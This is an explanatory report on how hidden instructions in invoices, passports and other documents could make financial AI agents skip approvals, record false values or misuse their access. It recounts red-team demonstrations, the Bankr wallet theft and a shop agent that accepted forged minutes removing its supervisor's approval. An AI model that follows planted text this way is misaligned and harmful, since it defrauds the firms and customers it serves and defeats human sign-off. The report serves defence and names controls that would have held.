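# Hidden instructions in invoices and identity documents: how they could make financial AI agents skip checks

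## How AI agents process invoices and identity documents, and how a document can change what they do

Companies and banks increasingly use AI agents to read the documents that suppliers and customers send them. An AI agent is a language model that can carry out tasks using tools such as a database, a payment system or email. Some agents work in accounts payable, where a company checks, approves and pays its suppliers' invoices. An agent there may read an invoice, draft the bookkeeping entry and, in some products, send the money. Financial firms also use agents for know your customer (KYC) checks, which establish who a customer is. In these checks, an agent may read a passport and company papers, rate the customer's risk and prepare the decision on whether to open an account.

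Invoices and identity documents come from outsiders, a few of whom are fraudsters. Indirect prompt injection is text placed in material an AI system reads, which the system then follows as if its operator had written it. In finance, the obvious goal is a waived check, meaning an approval or due diligence step that the firm should have carried out but skipped or reduced because of text in a document. Some specialists and vendors would put the safeguard in the model, some in the design of the system around it, and some in ordinary financial controls and human sign-off, meaning a person's approval before an action takes effect. Much depends on what the agents do at each step, and on which steps firms have handed over to them.

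### From invoice to payment

An invoice usually arrives by email as a PDF. Extraction then turns the document into named fields, such as supplier, amount and bank account. A clerk or a program matches those fields to the purchase order and the delivery record, so that the company pays only for what it ordered and received. Next, a rule engine, which is ordinary software that applies fixed conditions to fields without a language model, sends any invoice above a set amount, the approval threshold, to one or more managers. Before payment, accounts payable also compares the bank account on the invoice with the one on the supplier's record. Fraudsters often pose as a real supplier and announce a new account, so careful companies call the supplier on a number they already have before accepting the change.

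Microsoft sells an agent for this work inside Business Central, its accounting software for smaller companies. It scheduled a public preview for 4 July 2025 and general release for 7 November 2025. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview (preview)* lists eleven steps and who does each one. The agent picks up unread mail, extracts the invoice, looks for the supplier in the company's records, suggests the accounting entries and writes a draft. A person, the "agent supervisor", reviews the incoming email, helps when the agent cannot identify the supplier, and can correct the draft. If the agent creates a record for a new supplier, the software blocks that record until a person clears it, usually after a call to the supplier's finance department. The agent has no function for clearing suppliers. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* says that the agent never posts an invoice on its own and that Microsoft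 tested it with malicious invoices, but gives no results.

That arrangement is cautious, but according to the preview documentation, Microsoft intends some of the human steps to become optional in time, depending on how the customer configures the agent. The agent works through the program's pages much as a human user would, using AI to choose each step based on the context. When the software rejects an entry, the agent can read the error message and adjust its input. The supplier's invoice is part of the context, so the supplier could have some influence on which steps the agent takes.

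Other vendors let their software do more. Ramp, a US company that sells corporate cards and bill-payment software, has software that reviews invoices against the customer's written policy. It can turn a draft into a bill automatically when every policy check passes and its recent accounting codes for that supplier have been accurate. The bill then goes to the customer's usual approvers. For eligible invoices, the software can also create a virtual card for the exact amount and enter the card details in the supplier's payment portal on the due date. Ramp also reports that its agents have issued 90,000 approval recommendations and that customers accepted 90% of them. That rate could mean that the recommendations were good or that approvers had stopped looking closely.

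Bacudo (2026), in *Payouts.com launches AI agents for finance operations*, describes a product that sets up new suppliers, runs compliance checks and executes payments, and refers decisions outside preset limits to a person. Tipalti, another payments company, lets customers choose which activities need a person's approval, and expects them to give the agent more of the work as their confidence grows (PYMNTS, *Tipalti Advances Agentic AI with New AP Agent*). The furthest step so far is an October 2026 pilot in which Visa and the billing companies BILL and Billtrust are letting agents start and complete invoice payments with no human authentication (Smith, *Visa teams up with billing firms to enable AI-driven invoice payments*). Vendors' announcements give little information about how many customers switch such features on, but Forrester's *Top Agentic AI Use Cases For AP Automation In 2026*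 reports that some enterprises already run particular accounts payable tasks end to end with minimal human intervention, though maturity varies widely from task to task.

### From upload to customer account

A KYC check begins when an applicant photographs or uploads documents. For a private person, these may be a passport and a utility bill. A company sends far more. The AI developer Anthropic offers financial firms a KYC template, and one of its instruction files, *kyc-doc-parse*, lists certificates of incorporation, registers of members, declarations of ultimate ownership, tax forms and evidence of where the money comes from. Text recognition turns the images into text, and extraction sorts the text into fields such as name, date of birth, nationality and owners. The firm then checks those fields against outside sources to confirm that the person or company exists. It also searches for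 every name in sanctions lists, news reports of wrongdoing, and lists of politically exposed persons (people in prominent public office and usually their relatives and close associates).

The firm computes a risk rating from the fields and the search results. Every customer goes through customer due diligence, the legally required checks on identity, ownership and purpose, before and during the relationship. Customers with a high rating also go through enhanced due diligence, the additional checks required when a customer or transaction carries a higher risk of money laundering. These typically include proof of how the customer became wealthy, a senior manager's approval and closer monitoring afterwards. The firm then accepts or refuses the customer, or passes the case up for a decision.

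The triggers for enhanced checks vary between firms. skills.sh's *kyc-rules*, a public copy of the rating instructions in Anthropic's template, lists the typical factors. The rating goes up for a nationality or jurisdiction on the firm's high-risk list, trusts and other complex structures, each extra layer of ownership, and a vague or unsupported account of where the funds come from. A confirmed politically exposed person makes the rating high outright, and any hit on a sanctions list or in adverse news is escalated. Most of these factors come from the applicant's own papers. The name searches use outside data but still depend on the names in those papers.

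Banks have strong reasons to automate this work. They often assign 10 to 15% of their employees to KYC and anti-money-laundering work, and agents could cut the time spent on KYC by 30 to 70%, according to an October 2026 report by the consultancy McKinsey, covered in The Tribune's *Agentic AI could strengthen financial-crime prevention, but governance, cost hurdles limit adoption*. CafeF's *McKinsey*, a Vietnamese-language article on the same report, says that about 30% of handling time goes to due diligence analysis, 25% to collecting and preparing data, and about 15% each to opening the file, rating the risk, and reporting and approval.

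The best-described case is Goldman Sachs, which developed agents for client onboarding with Anthropic's model Claude, according to American Banker's *Goldman equips AI agents to do trade accounting, onboarding*. Goldman's chief information officer, Marco Argenti, says the agents review documents, extract names and companies, and determine whether the bank needs another document or whether a client's spouse, as co-owner of a company, needs a separate KYC check. Argenti calls these "micro decisions within boundaries" that rest on reasoning rather than rules. Rule-based systems and people remain in the process, but a dishonest applicant would want to influence whether the agents ask for another document or open another check.

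Anthropic's *Agents for financial services* describes a ready-made KYC screener that assembles files, reviews documents and packages difficult cases for compliance staff. It can run beside an analyst or autonomously, and Anthropic says that in both modes users approve its work before anyone acts on it. Zamir's *Anthropic released a KYC agent* says that one component reads the documents into fields, a second applies the firm's policy rules, a third screens the names, and a fourth bundles whatever needs a person's attention. Zamir, who works for Sardine, which sells a competing product, stresses the template's gaps, above all that it has no means of detecting forged documents. Zamir also says that the template doesn't cover business ownership, which seems inconsistent with instruction files that ask for ownership declarations and score the layers of ownership. According to Zamir, Sardine's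 own agent resolves more than 95% of sanctions-screening alerts at one US bank without a person.

JP Morgan intended to have agents run client onboarding, cutting a process of up to five days to less than a minute, according to WatersTechnology's *How banks are utilizing new AI forms in their KYC process*. Incore Bank in Switzerland has completed a trial in which agents extracted customer data, looked for risk factors and scored the risk under human oversight. The Paypers' *Kyndryl, Incore Bank, Google Cloud pilot agentic AI KYC* reports the companies' figure of up to 99% accuracy in extraction, but accuracy on honest documents doesn't show how agents would handle hostile ones. Agents' answers also vary without any attack. In the evaluations that McKinsey cites, the least consistent agent gave a different answer to the same input in roughly one run in four, as The Tribune reports. A bank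 therefore can't infer tampering from an odd rating alone.

### How text in a document becomes an instruction

The developer of an invoice agent writes instructions in ordinary language, such as to read the invoice, find the order, and send invoices for large amounts to a manager. When an invoice arrives, the software joins its text to those instructions in one prompt. The model receives the prompt as a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments, and predicts what follows one token at a time. It produces both its summary of the invoice and its choice of tool this way. The prompt may include labels that mark where the invoice begins and ends, but the model processes those as tokens too.

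*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and written by David C, a technical director there, contrasts this with an older problem. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. For years attackers typed commands into web forms and databases ran them, until programmers adopted parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's input so that the database engine can never run the input as a command. A language model has no equivalent place to put the invoice, because inside the model there is "only ever 'next token'".

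Developers can still train a model to give its operator's instructions priority, scan documents for suspicious text, or mark the untrusted part. Anthropic's template marks it by telling the model that everything in an applicant's documents is data to extract, however it is phrased. David C accepts that such techniques make attacks harder, but thinks they are added on top of a technology that does not itself separate instructions from data, and so expects that developers may never eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. That forecast applies to the present kind of model, and how far the remaining risk can be reduced has to be measured.

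Planted text can do harm just by changing an agent's recommendation. SecurityWeek's *The Hidden Instructions That Can Hijack AI Agents* relays a case from the security company Bowbridge, in which a buyer asked an agent to find the cheapest of several supplier quotes. One quote contained planted text, and the agent recommended it although it was the most expensive. The price comparison failed because the same model both read and ranked the quotes. Extracting the prices and having a rule engine sort them, with a person checking the winning figure against the quote, would have prevented this. Bowbridge, which recommends scanning documents before agents see them, calls this a real-world example but names no company.

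### The confused deputy

A supplier is allowed to send an invoice, but not to approve one, see other suppliers' prices or edit bank details in the customer's system. The agent that reads the invoice may be able to do all three. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone with fewer rights gets it to use its rights on their behalf. An applicant for a bank account could do the same with a KYC agent that can search the customer database or close a case.

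Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy by making the program check on whose behalf it acts. David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable" because it can't reliably track which words came from whom. He therefore advises developers to assume the worst case, that the attacker has direct access to every tool the agent can call. His article also cites a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes material from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent reading a supplier's invoice could then do only what the supplier could, which is submit a bill.

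Products differ in how they set an agent's permissions. SecurityWeek notes that agents generally inherit their user's privileges, so an agent working for a finance director can usually do what the director can. Microsoft gives its Payables Agent its own identity, and an administrator chooses what that identity can see and change.

Permissions don't prevent every attack, though, even when an administrator sets them well. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes indirect prompt injection as text that influences an agent beyond the authority granted to that text. It shows that this can happen while the agent stays within its permissions, so a permission check would not stop it. In the experiments, GPT-5 recommended one of three options to simulated users, in 144 test cases per condition. The seller of one option could add text for the agent to read but could change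 nothing else. This raised the share of users who authorised the seller's option by an average of 77, 47 and 34 percentage points in the three test environments. The agent no longer compared the options impartially, and the user's final approval did not make up for it. The seller could not have influenced a comparison that used only the public facts about the options, which stayed the same throughout. The users were simulated, so the numbers may not carry over to people.

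### Three effects on a check

Planted text can do three different kinds of damage in these workflows, and each calls for a different control.

- A *skipped step*: the agent leaves out something it should have done, such as asking for an approval or requesting a document. The control that holds is a gate outside the agent, for example a payment system that refuses to pay until the approvals exist.
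- A *false value*: the agent writes a wrong amount, name or owner into a field, and a rule engine applies its rule correctly to the wrong input. The log shows every rule working. The control that holds is a comparison with a source that the sender of the document does not control.
- *Misused rights*: the agent uses its access for something unrelated to the document, such as sending records elsewhere. The control that holds is to withhold that access from the agent.

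A skipped step and a false value both produce a waived check. Misused rights may leave every check on the document intact.

### A 48,000 euro invoice

Suppose a manufacturer receives an invoice for 48,000 euros from a supplier it knows, and the invoice lists a new bank account. Company policy requires two people to approve any invoice above 10,000 euros. If all goes well, the agent extracts the fields, the invoice matches an order and a delivery, the rule engine sends it to two managers for approval, and someone calls the supplier about the account. The supplier doesn't recognise the account, so the fraud fails.

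Planted text could make the agent skip the two approvals required at the threshold if the agent itself can mark an invoice as approved. The agent would treat both approvals as given and move the invoice on to payment. The payment system could prevent this by accepting approvals only from the managers' own logins. Planted text could also make the agent skip the call to the supplier if the agent can edit supplier records. The block that Microsoft describes would stop an agent from bringing a new supplier into use, but a new account for an existing supplier needs a separate hold.

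A false value would enter when the agent extracts data from the document. If the agent records 4,800 for an invoice above the 10,000 approval threshold, the rule engine won't ask for a second approver. This may not help the fraudster much, because a payment that uses the same field will also be 4,800. The full sum is at risk only if the threshold check and the payment take their amounts from different places, so both should use one amount, and it should match the purchase order. The bank account field is more dangerous. If the model fills in whether the account has changed and wrongly reports no change, nobody calls the supplier. The check doesn't depend on the model's answer if software compares the invoice's account number directly with the one on the supplier's record and pays only the account on record.

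A hidden instruction could make the agent misuse its access rights as soon as it reads the invoice, whether or not the 48,000 euros are paid. An agent that can write to all supplier records could alter a different supplier's account, and one that can send email could send price lists to a competitor. Two managers could rightly refuse the invoice the next morning and never learn of either action. The fault would lie in the agent's overly broad access, since an agent that could only read one order and couldn't send email would be unable to do either.

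Exposure varies widely between products. Microsoft's agent cannot approve or post, so it cannot skip an approval, but a false value could still end up in the draft that a supervisor reviews. In Visa's pilot, nobody authenticates the payment when the agent makes it, so any limits the customer set beforehand have to take the place of the two managers' checks.

### An applicant who needs enhanced due diligence

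Suppose next that a property company applies for a bank account. A holding company owns it, a trust owns the holding company, and behind the trust are a former government minister and the minister's spouse. The money comes from the sale of an earlier business. Under the typical factors, the trust, the layers of ownership and the former minister each raise the risk rating, and the minister's involvement alone makes it high. The bank should ask for the sale contract, run a separate check on the spouse and get a senior manager's approval.

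Some agents, including Goldman's, decide what else the bank needs, and a check could be skipped at that point. Text planted in the ownership chart could lead the agent to treat the sale contract and the check on the spouse as unnecessary and submit the file as complete. This could happen because only the agent's judgement determines what evidence to request. A case system that sets the required items based on the rating, and keeps the file open until all of them are present, would prevent this.

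The false value does more harm here than in the invoice, because a single wrong field disables two controls. If the extracted ownership record stops at the holding company, the rule engine finds one layer and no trust, and rates the applicant for standard due diligence. The sanctions and political-exposure search also comes back clean, because it did not include the minister's name. The instruction in skills.sh to apply the rules to the applicant's record, and take no instructions from it, does not help, since the rules stage already follows it. Ownership data from a company register would expose the gap, although many trusts appear in no public register.

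Dividing the work among several agents does not remove this problem. *KYA* (Quadri, 2026) describes an imaginary US bank with separate agents for verifying documents, screening for sanctions and reviewing risk, and a fourth that coordinates them. One threat it lists is influence spreading from the document agent to the coordinator, which shows no warning signs of its own. In the property company's case, the screening and risk agents would see only the shortened record, not the ownership chart. If the bank compares that record with an outside source before passing it on, the error does not reach the other agents.

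Some fields can't be checked well against an outside source. For example, whether the sale of a business plausibly explains an applicant's wealth is a matter of judgement. CafeF reports that McKinsey found AI weaker at this kind of evaluation than at tasks where data can confirm the answer. If planted text sways the judgement, there is no wrong number for a reviewer to find, so the remaining control is for an analyst to read the sale contract itself rather than the agent's summary.

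Misuse of the agent's access rights would affect the records of the bank's other customers, while the property company's own rating could still be correct. Bulatov's *KYC in the age of LLMs* recounts how researchers at the security company TrendAI got a test system to send out stored personal data after it read a passport. This was a failure of access limits, and a document reader with no route to the customer database would have prevented it.

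## Documented cases, from laboratory demonstrations to stolen funds

Most of the public evidence comes from security researchers, who attacked systems they had built or live products whose owners they then warned. In at least one case, thieves used planted text to steal money from a cryptocurrency wallet, and hidden instructions have turned up in real websites and documents. But as of early December 2026, there seems to be no published case in which a document made a real firm pay an invoice without approval or skip due diligence on a customer.

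### Tests on purpose-built systems

TrendAI's passport test is the closest public demonstration to an attack on a bank's KYC process. Sean Park, a researcher at TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro, presented it at a San Francisco conference in March 2026. According to Trend Micro's *TrendAI™ at [un]prompted 2026* (2026), Park's team built a KYC pipeline from widely available parts, including Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and a small customer database. The agent could read and write database records, including those of people other than the applicant. When it processed a passport containing planted text, it fetched other customers' records and displayed them on the applicant's verification page. Biometric Update reported instead that the data went to an outside address.

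The team then ran 2,600 automated tests on 13 models to find the planted texts that worked best. Because of that aim, and because Trend Micro's summary gives no success rate for any model, a bank can't infer from the tests how often an ordinary attempt would succeed. Strict rules on the format of the data didn't stop the leak either, because a format rule can check that a field contains a name but not that it's the right person's name.

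In this test, the agent misused its access rights. Trend Micro doesn't describe the pipeline approving an applicant it should have refused, so the test did not demonstrate a skipped check, although an agent that can write to other customers' records could presumably alter a risk rating too. The limit on database access failed, and a connection that returned only the current applicant's record would have left the agent with nothing to leak. Simonchik (2026), in *The New KYC Threat Model*, points out that Trend Micro presented this as a research demonstration, not a breach of a working system. Simonchik wrote for Incode, which sells identity checks and would have some reason to exaggerate the danger.

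Snyk, which sells security tools to software developers, tested a credit assessment in *Prompt Injection Exploits Invisible PDF Text to Pass Credit Score Analysis*. In an imaginary bank's app, the customer uploads a financial statement as a PDF, software extracts all the text, and a language model rates the customer's credit as excellent, fair or poor. The model had no tools and could only return a rating. Snyk uploaded two statements that looked identical to a person. The model rated the clean one "poor", as its figures warranted, and the one with planted text "excellent".

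The rating was false. The planted text also contained a false claim of a bank manager's support and a request to record that the manager had signed off. Neither had any effect because the model was limited to a one-word answer. In a product where the model also fills in the approver's name, the same text might have produced a false record of human sign-off.

Snyk used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was already old when the company published the demonstration, and showed one result for each file without repeated trials. Current models may well resist that particular text. The app's developers had followed common advice by keeping their rules separate from the customer's text and restricting the model to three possible answers. These measures didn't help, since "excellent" was one of the permitted answers. The app failed to separate reading the statement from judging it. It would have resisted the attack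 if it had taken income and spending figures directly from the customer's bank or a credit bureau and used a rule engine to compute the rating.

### Live banking and finance products

Thomas Vissers and Tim Van hamme of the security company Blue41 tested the AI assistant of bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers, and described the test in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (2026). The assistant can look up a customer's transactions and answer questions about them. The sender of a bank transfer writes its description, so a stranger can put text in front of the assistant by making a very small payment. Vissers and Van hamme sent 0.02 euros with planted text in the description. When the account holder asked for recent transactions, the assistant displayed a request to log in again that appeared to come from the bank. The request could also refer to the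 customer's real transactions, which makes it far more convincing than an ordinary phishing email.

This was a controlled demonstration, and the researchers report no customer losses. The effect was misused rights in a broad sense, because a stranger used the assistant's access to account data and its place inside the bank's app. No approval or due diligence step was involved. The control that failed was bunq's text filtering. Blue41 shows it catching a crude attempt with high confidence but missing a more careful one that looked too much like an ordinary payment description. A rule in the app that stopped the assistant from showing outside links or asking for login details would have worked whatever the description contained. Blue41 and bunq later confirmed together that the bank's changes had fixed the vulnerability. Blue41 sells monitoring of agents' behaviour, so its conclusion that filters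 aren't enough suits its business, but the filter did fail on a live product.

In another live case, the attack came through an invoice. The security firm Positive Security tested the assistant at the bank where it has its business account, which it doesn't name. The assistant could see customer data and prepare actions such as adding a payee. In Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026), a researcher uploads an invoice PDF and asks the assistant to add the payee from it, a normal request for a small company. The bank's website didn't treat the assistant's answer as plain text, so code from the invoice ran inside the customer's logged-in session.

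From there an attacker could have made requests to the bank in the customer's name. The researchers retrieved only their own email address. They judged that the only remaining barrier to emptying the account was multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a confirmation on the customer's phone. They also delivered the attack through the reference text of one-cent transfers. That version is less convincing because, in the recording, they repeated some of the instructions in their own question to the assistant.

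The effect was again a misuse of rights. No invoice was paid, and the second proof of identity was still in place. The control that failed was an old web security rule that a site should display outside text as text and never run it. The bank first classified the problem as one that could affect only the user's own session. After the researchers corrected this, it deployed a fix on 15 July 2026, two days after their first report and within hours of acknowledging it.

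Ramp, whose invoice software can issue cards and pay suppliers, had a similar problem in a different product. Its spreadsheet agent can edit a sheet without a person approving each change. PromptArmor's *Ramp's Sheets AI Exfiltrates Financials* (2026) shows that planted text could lead the agent to insert formulas that contacted outside servers and could send them a company's financial data. Ramp's security team said the problem was fixed on 16 March 2026. Blocking formulas that contact unknown addresses, or requiring a person's approval before the agent inserts one, would have prevented this.

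All three live cases involve misused rights, which may reflect who can run such tests as much as where the danger lies. An outside researcher can open a bank account or sign up for a spreadsheet tool and watch how the assistant responds. An invoice agent inside a manufacturer is much harder to test this way, because the person who sends the invoice never sees what the agent does with it. Even at the business bank, according to Positive Security, the flaw was easy to find, but testers needed a particular kind of account to look for it.

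### The losses at Bankr

The clearest case of theft involved two AI systems, Grok and Bankr. Grok is the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Bankr is a cryptocurrency service whose bot carries out trades and transfers that users request in ordinary language, including in public posts on X. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that deals with it, including Grok's.

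On 4 May 2026 an X user obtained 3 billion DRB, a minor cryptocurrency token, from Grok's wallet. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026), the user posted an encoded message, Grok decoded it in a public reply, and Bankr's bot treated the reply as an order from the wallet's owner. The attacker had apparently first got a Bankr membership token into Grok's wallet, which expanded what the wallet was allowed to transfer. The original post has disappeared, so this account relies on other posts from that night and the public record of the transfer.

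CryptoSlate values the stolen funds at roughly 155,000 to 200,000 dollars, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* (2026) at about 200,000, and the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* at 150,000 to 200,000. Bankr's developer, who uses the name 0xDeployer, said that 80% of the funds had been returned and that the token's community would discuss the remaining 20%. Some reports describe the part the attacker kept as an informal reward for finding the flaw.

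An earlier version of Bankr's agent had a fixed rule to ignore replies from Grok, because the developers had foreseen that one model's output could become another's instruction. When they rewrote the agent, they left the rule out. Bankr has since added a stronger block. It already offered wallet owners a read-only mode, a list of permitted recipients and a switch that turns off orders from X replies. A list of permitted recipients, enforced by ordinary code, would have stopped the transfer whatever Grok had written. But the wallet had been created automatically, and it isn't clear that anyone was managing its settings.

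Bankr's bot was a clear example of a confused deputy, since it misused the wallet's rights on a stranger's behalf. The case involved no document, but the same problem could arise in accounts payable if a payment agent accepted an invoice-reading agent's summary as proof of approval.

Bankr suffered a second and possibly larger loss two weeks later. On 19 May it announced that an attacker had accessed 14 wallets, according to Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026). Bankr halted all transactions and promised to reimburse everyone affected. Some users reported losing as much as 150,000 dollars from a single wallet, but the total loss is unconfirmed. Yu Xian, founder of the blockchain security firm SlowMist, blamed the trust between Grok and Bankr's bot and listed prompt injection among the attacker's methods. Yu also identified three addresses linked to the attacker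 that together held 440,000 dollars.

Other details point to stolen private keys instead. One victim, the entrepreneur Austen Allred, found no sign that anyone had logged in to his Bankr account. Bankr told victims to abandon the affected wallets and create new ones on a clean device, which is the usual response to leaked keys. Tricking an agent into making a transfer wouldn't normally leak them. Until Bankr publishes a full explanation, only the 4 May loss can be confidently attributed to planted text.

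### Planted text in real websites and documents

In mid-2026 the security company Zscaler described two sets of malicious websites that contained instructions for AI agents. One set posed as technical documentation for a piece of software and claimed that the reader needed a developer licence costing about three dollars. The person behind it had ten public code repositories, each linking to a similar site. To test whether agents would pay, Zscaler built one that could browse the web and make payments, and ran it with 26 models. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports that four paid: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and Meta's Llama models from versions 3.2 and 3.3, one from each.

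The websites were real, but Zscaler ran the agent in a closed environment with no actual funds and deliberately set no spending limit. A limit might not have helped much. Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media that the amounts may be deliberately small, to stay below fraud alerts and typical agent spending limits. This was a misuse of rights, because the agent spent money on something its user hadn't asked for. A payment system that pays only approved payees, or asks a person before the first payment to a new one, would have worked even for three dollars.

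The other set imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, with planted text meant to make agents treat the fake site as genuine. An agent that does so produces a false value, here a wrong answer about who someone is, which is close to a failed KYC check. When Zscaler gave the models the official site for comparison, none of the 26 accepted the fake. Without that reference, GPT-5.4 accepted it in one set-up and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in another. This small test supports the idea that comparing data with an independent source protects against false values, although here the models made the comparison themselves.

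It is unclear whether anyone lost money to these sites. The payments to the attacker's cryptocurrency address were larger than the amounts the sites asked for, so they probably came from something else. Yet the OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, says the campaigns caused financial losses, which Zscaler didn't establish.

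Hidden instructions also appeared in a report on tokenised deposits (bank deposits recorded on a blockchain) published by the company RWA.io. Text invisible to human readers told AI systems to present the company favourably. In *I Found a Prompt Injection Attack*, the newsletter writer richturrin describes uploading the report to four assistants and asking which company was the leading source in the field. ChatGPT and SuperGrok named RWA.io. Claude also named it but warned that the file contained hidden instructions, and Gemini gave a different answer.

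The result was a false value, or at least a slanted one. The test is weak because an assistant might name RWA.io even without the planted text, since RWA.io published the report, and nobody tested a clean copy. RWA.io's chief executive said the company hadn't known about the text and was tracing its source. A researcher at a Korean payments institute noticed it only because he had converted the PDF to plain text for a database. The missing control was a comparison of the text a person sees with the text extracted from the file.

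The best measurement of how often people plant text in documents they submit comes from recruitment. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined about 200,000 real résumés from the hiring platform hireEZ and found hidden injections in about 1% of them. The number rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025, according to *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026). More than 90% of the injected texts contained no explicit instruction, so a filter that looks for commands would miss most of them.

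For ethical reasons, the researchers did not test whether the hidden text changed any hiring outcome, and people make the final screening decisions at hireEZ. Some applicants may have used a template without knowing what was in it. The 1% rate can't be assumed to hold for invoices or KYC uploads. A job applicant who gets caught loses one application, while a supplier risks the contract and possibly prosecution, so the rate could be much lower. However, the few who try it would be after money.

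OffSeq's *Web-Based Indirect Prompt Injection Observed in the Wild* summarises research on malicious web pages, including the first observed attempt to get past an AI system that reviews advertisements. The summary doesn't establish whether the attempt succeeded. If it did, text supplied by the party under review made the check give the wrong result. Firms face the same risk from suppliers and account applicants.

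### Why there is no recorded case of an unapproved invoice

The closest published example of a document that removed an approval check comes from the *Wall Street Journal*, where Anthropic let staff test an AI agent called Claudius that ran a small office shop with real money. A second agent, Seymour Cash, supervised Claudius and could refuse price cuts. In the *Journal*'s account, carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima, a reporter gave Claudius a PDF about the company's legal status and forged minutes of a board meeting. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Seymour's "approval authorities" and stopped all for-profit sales.

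Both agents accepted the forged resolution without question, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish*. The shop lost more than 1,000 dollars within three weeks, but the forgery accounts for only part of that because staff also talked the agent into giveaways and odd purchases. This is the only one of these cases in which a document clearly made an agent skip a step. Anyone could read the reporter's minutes, so a filter that looks for concealed text would have found none. The supervisor's authority failed because a document could revoke it. If the shop's software had required Seymour's approval for every price cut, and only an administrator could change that setting, the minutes would have had no effect.

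Articles on the risk for finance staff still present hidden instructions in invoices as a scenario. Klerk.ru's *Счет с подменой реквизитов, который видит только ИИ*, a late-2026 guide on a Russian accounting site, opens with an invented supplier email that makes an agent change the supplier's bank details. Its real examples, neither of which involves an invoice, are a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant that could have leaked company data and one in an AI browser that could have given away a login code. FinBox, a lending technology company, treats planted text in borrowers' documents as the next step for fraudsters and uses the case of Grok's wallet as its real example.

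The lack of reported cases may be partly because such attacks have had few chances to succeed. Microsoft's invoice agent can't post or approve anything, and many other products still send bills to human approvers. Criminals can also still obtain payments by posing as a supplier, without knowing which software the victim uses. But the lack of reports is weak evidence that nothing has happened, because a successful attack could easily go unnoticed.

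An attack through an invoice would look like ordinary invoice fraud. In *How AI is changing the fight against invoice fraud*, Kim, finance chief of the invoice software company Ottimate, says that four in ten organisations experienced invoice fraud or overpayment in the past year. Kim thinks the true figure is higher because companies often discover fraud late or never. If an attack sent money to the wrong account, the invoice would look normal on the screen, and an investigator would probably look for a hacked mailbox or a careless clerk. To find the cause, someone would have to extract the text from the original file and compare it with a record of what the agent did, so the company would need to have kept both the file and the record.

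A skipped due diligence check would be even harder to notice, because it causes no immediate loss. The applicant gets an account, the file looks complete, and the bank has no reason to reopen it until the customer does something suspicious, perhaps years later. Even then, the bank might blame an analyst's poor judgement.

Firms that find such a case have little reason to publish it. Positive Security did not name the bank in its case, and one version of Blue41's bunq study refers only to "a leading European bank". Incident databases can't make up for this. The OECD's monitor gathers its entries automatically from news reports, according to the AI Incident Database. It would therefore miss any case that a firm handled privately.

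| Evidence | Case | Effect | Control that would have held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown in a test | Passport in a purpose-built KYC pipeline, March 2026 | Misused rights: other customers' records exposed | Database access limited to the current applicant |
| Shown in a test | Financial statement in an imaginary bank's app | False value: credit rating changed from poor to excellent | Figures from an independent source, rated by a rule engine |
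| Shown in a test | Fake software licence on real websites, mid-2026; 4 of 26 models paid | Misused rights: payment the user had not asked for | Payment only to approved payees |
| Shown in a test, with real money | Forged board minutes in a newsroom shop | Skipped step: supervisor's approval switched off | Approval rules that only an administrator can change |
| Shown in a live product | bunq's assistant, April 2026 | Misused rights: phishing message inside the bank's app | Block on outside links and requests for login details |
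| Shown in a live product | Invoice PDF at an unnamed business bank, July 2026 | Misused rights: customer's session exposed | Assistant's answers displayed only as plain text |
| Shown in a live product | Ramp's spreadsheet agent, fixed March 2026 | Misused rights: financial data could leave the company | Approval for formulas that contact outside servers |
| Shown in live products | Tokenised-deposit report read by four assistants | False value: slanted recommendation | Comparison of visible and extracted text |
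| Caused a loss | Grok's wallet at Bankr, 4 May 2026: about $155,000 to $200,000, of which 80% came back | Misused rights: transfer to a stranger | List of permitted recipients |
| Caused a loss, cause disputed | 14 Bankr wallets, 19 May 2026: total unconfirmed | Unclear | Depends on whether the attacker had the private keys |

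## View one: make the model and its filters resist planted instructions

At bunq, the text filter missed a carefully worded attempt, and in Snyk's credit test the model changed a rating because of text in a document. Some specialists argue that developers can make both models and filters much better. They would train the model to put its operator's instructions above anything it reads in an invoice or a passport, and add filters to catch attacks that the training doesn't stop. They claim successful attacks can become rare enough for a business to manage, as companies already manage phishing, though they don't expect to stop every attack.

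### The comparison with phishing

OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, describes prompt injection in *Understanding prompt injections* as social engineering (manipulating people into acting against their own interests) adapted to AI. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about the agent in its web browser, it concedes that prompt injection, much like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It still expects to reduce the real-world risk significantly, mainly by attacking its own product before others do.

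OpenAI trained a language model to write planted instructions for its browser agent. The attacking model could test each attempt on a simulation of the agent, read the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders can't see, and revise. OpenAI then trained the agent against the attempts that worked. In one of them, an email in a user's inbox led the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive, although the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply. The agent treated the email as instructions instead of content. Requiring a person to confirm before sending would have stopped the letter.

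The phishing comparison is persuasive in accounts payable because fraudsters already deceive the clerks whose work the agent takes over. A company only needs an agent that fraudsters fool less often than they fool its staff, with losses small enough to absorb. Companies keep using email even though spam filters and staff training don't stop every phishing attempt.

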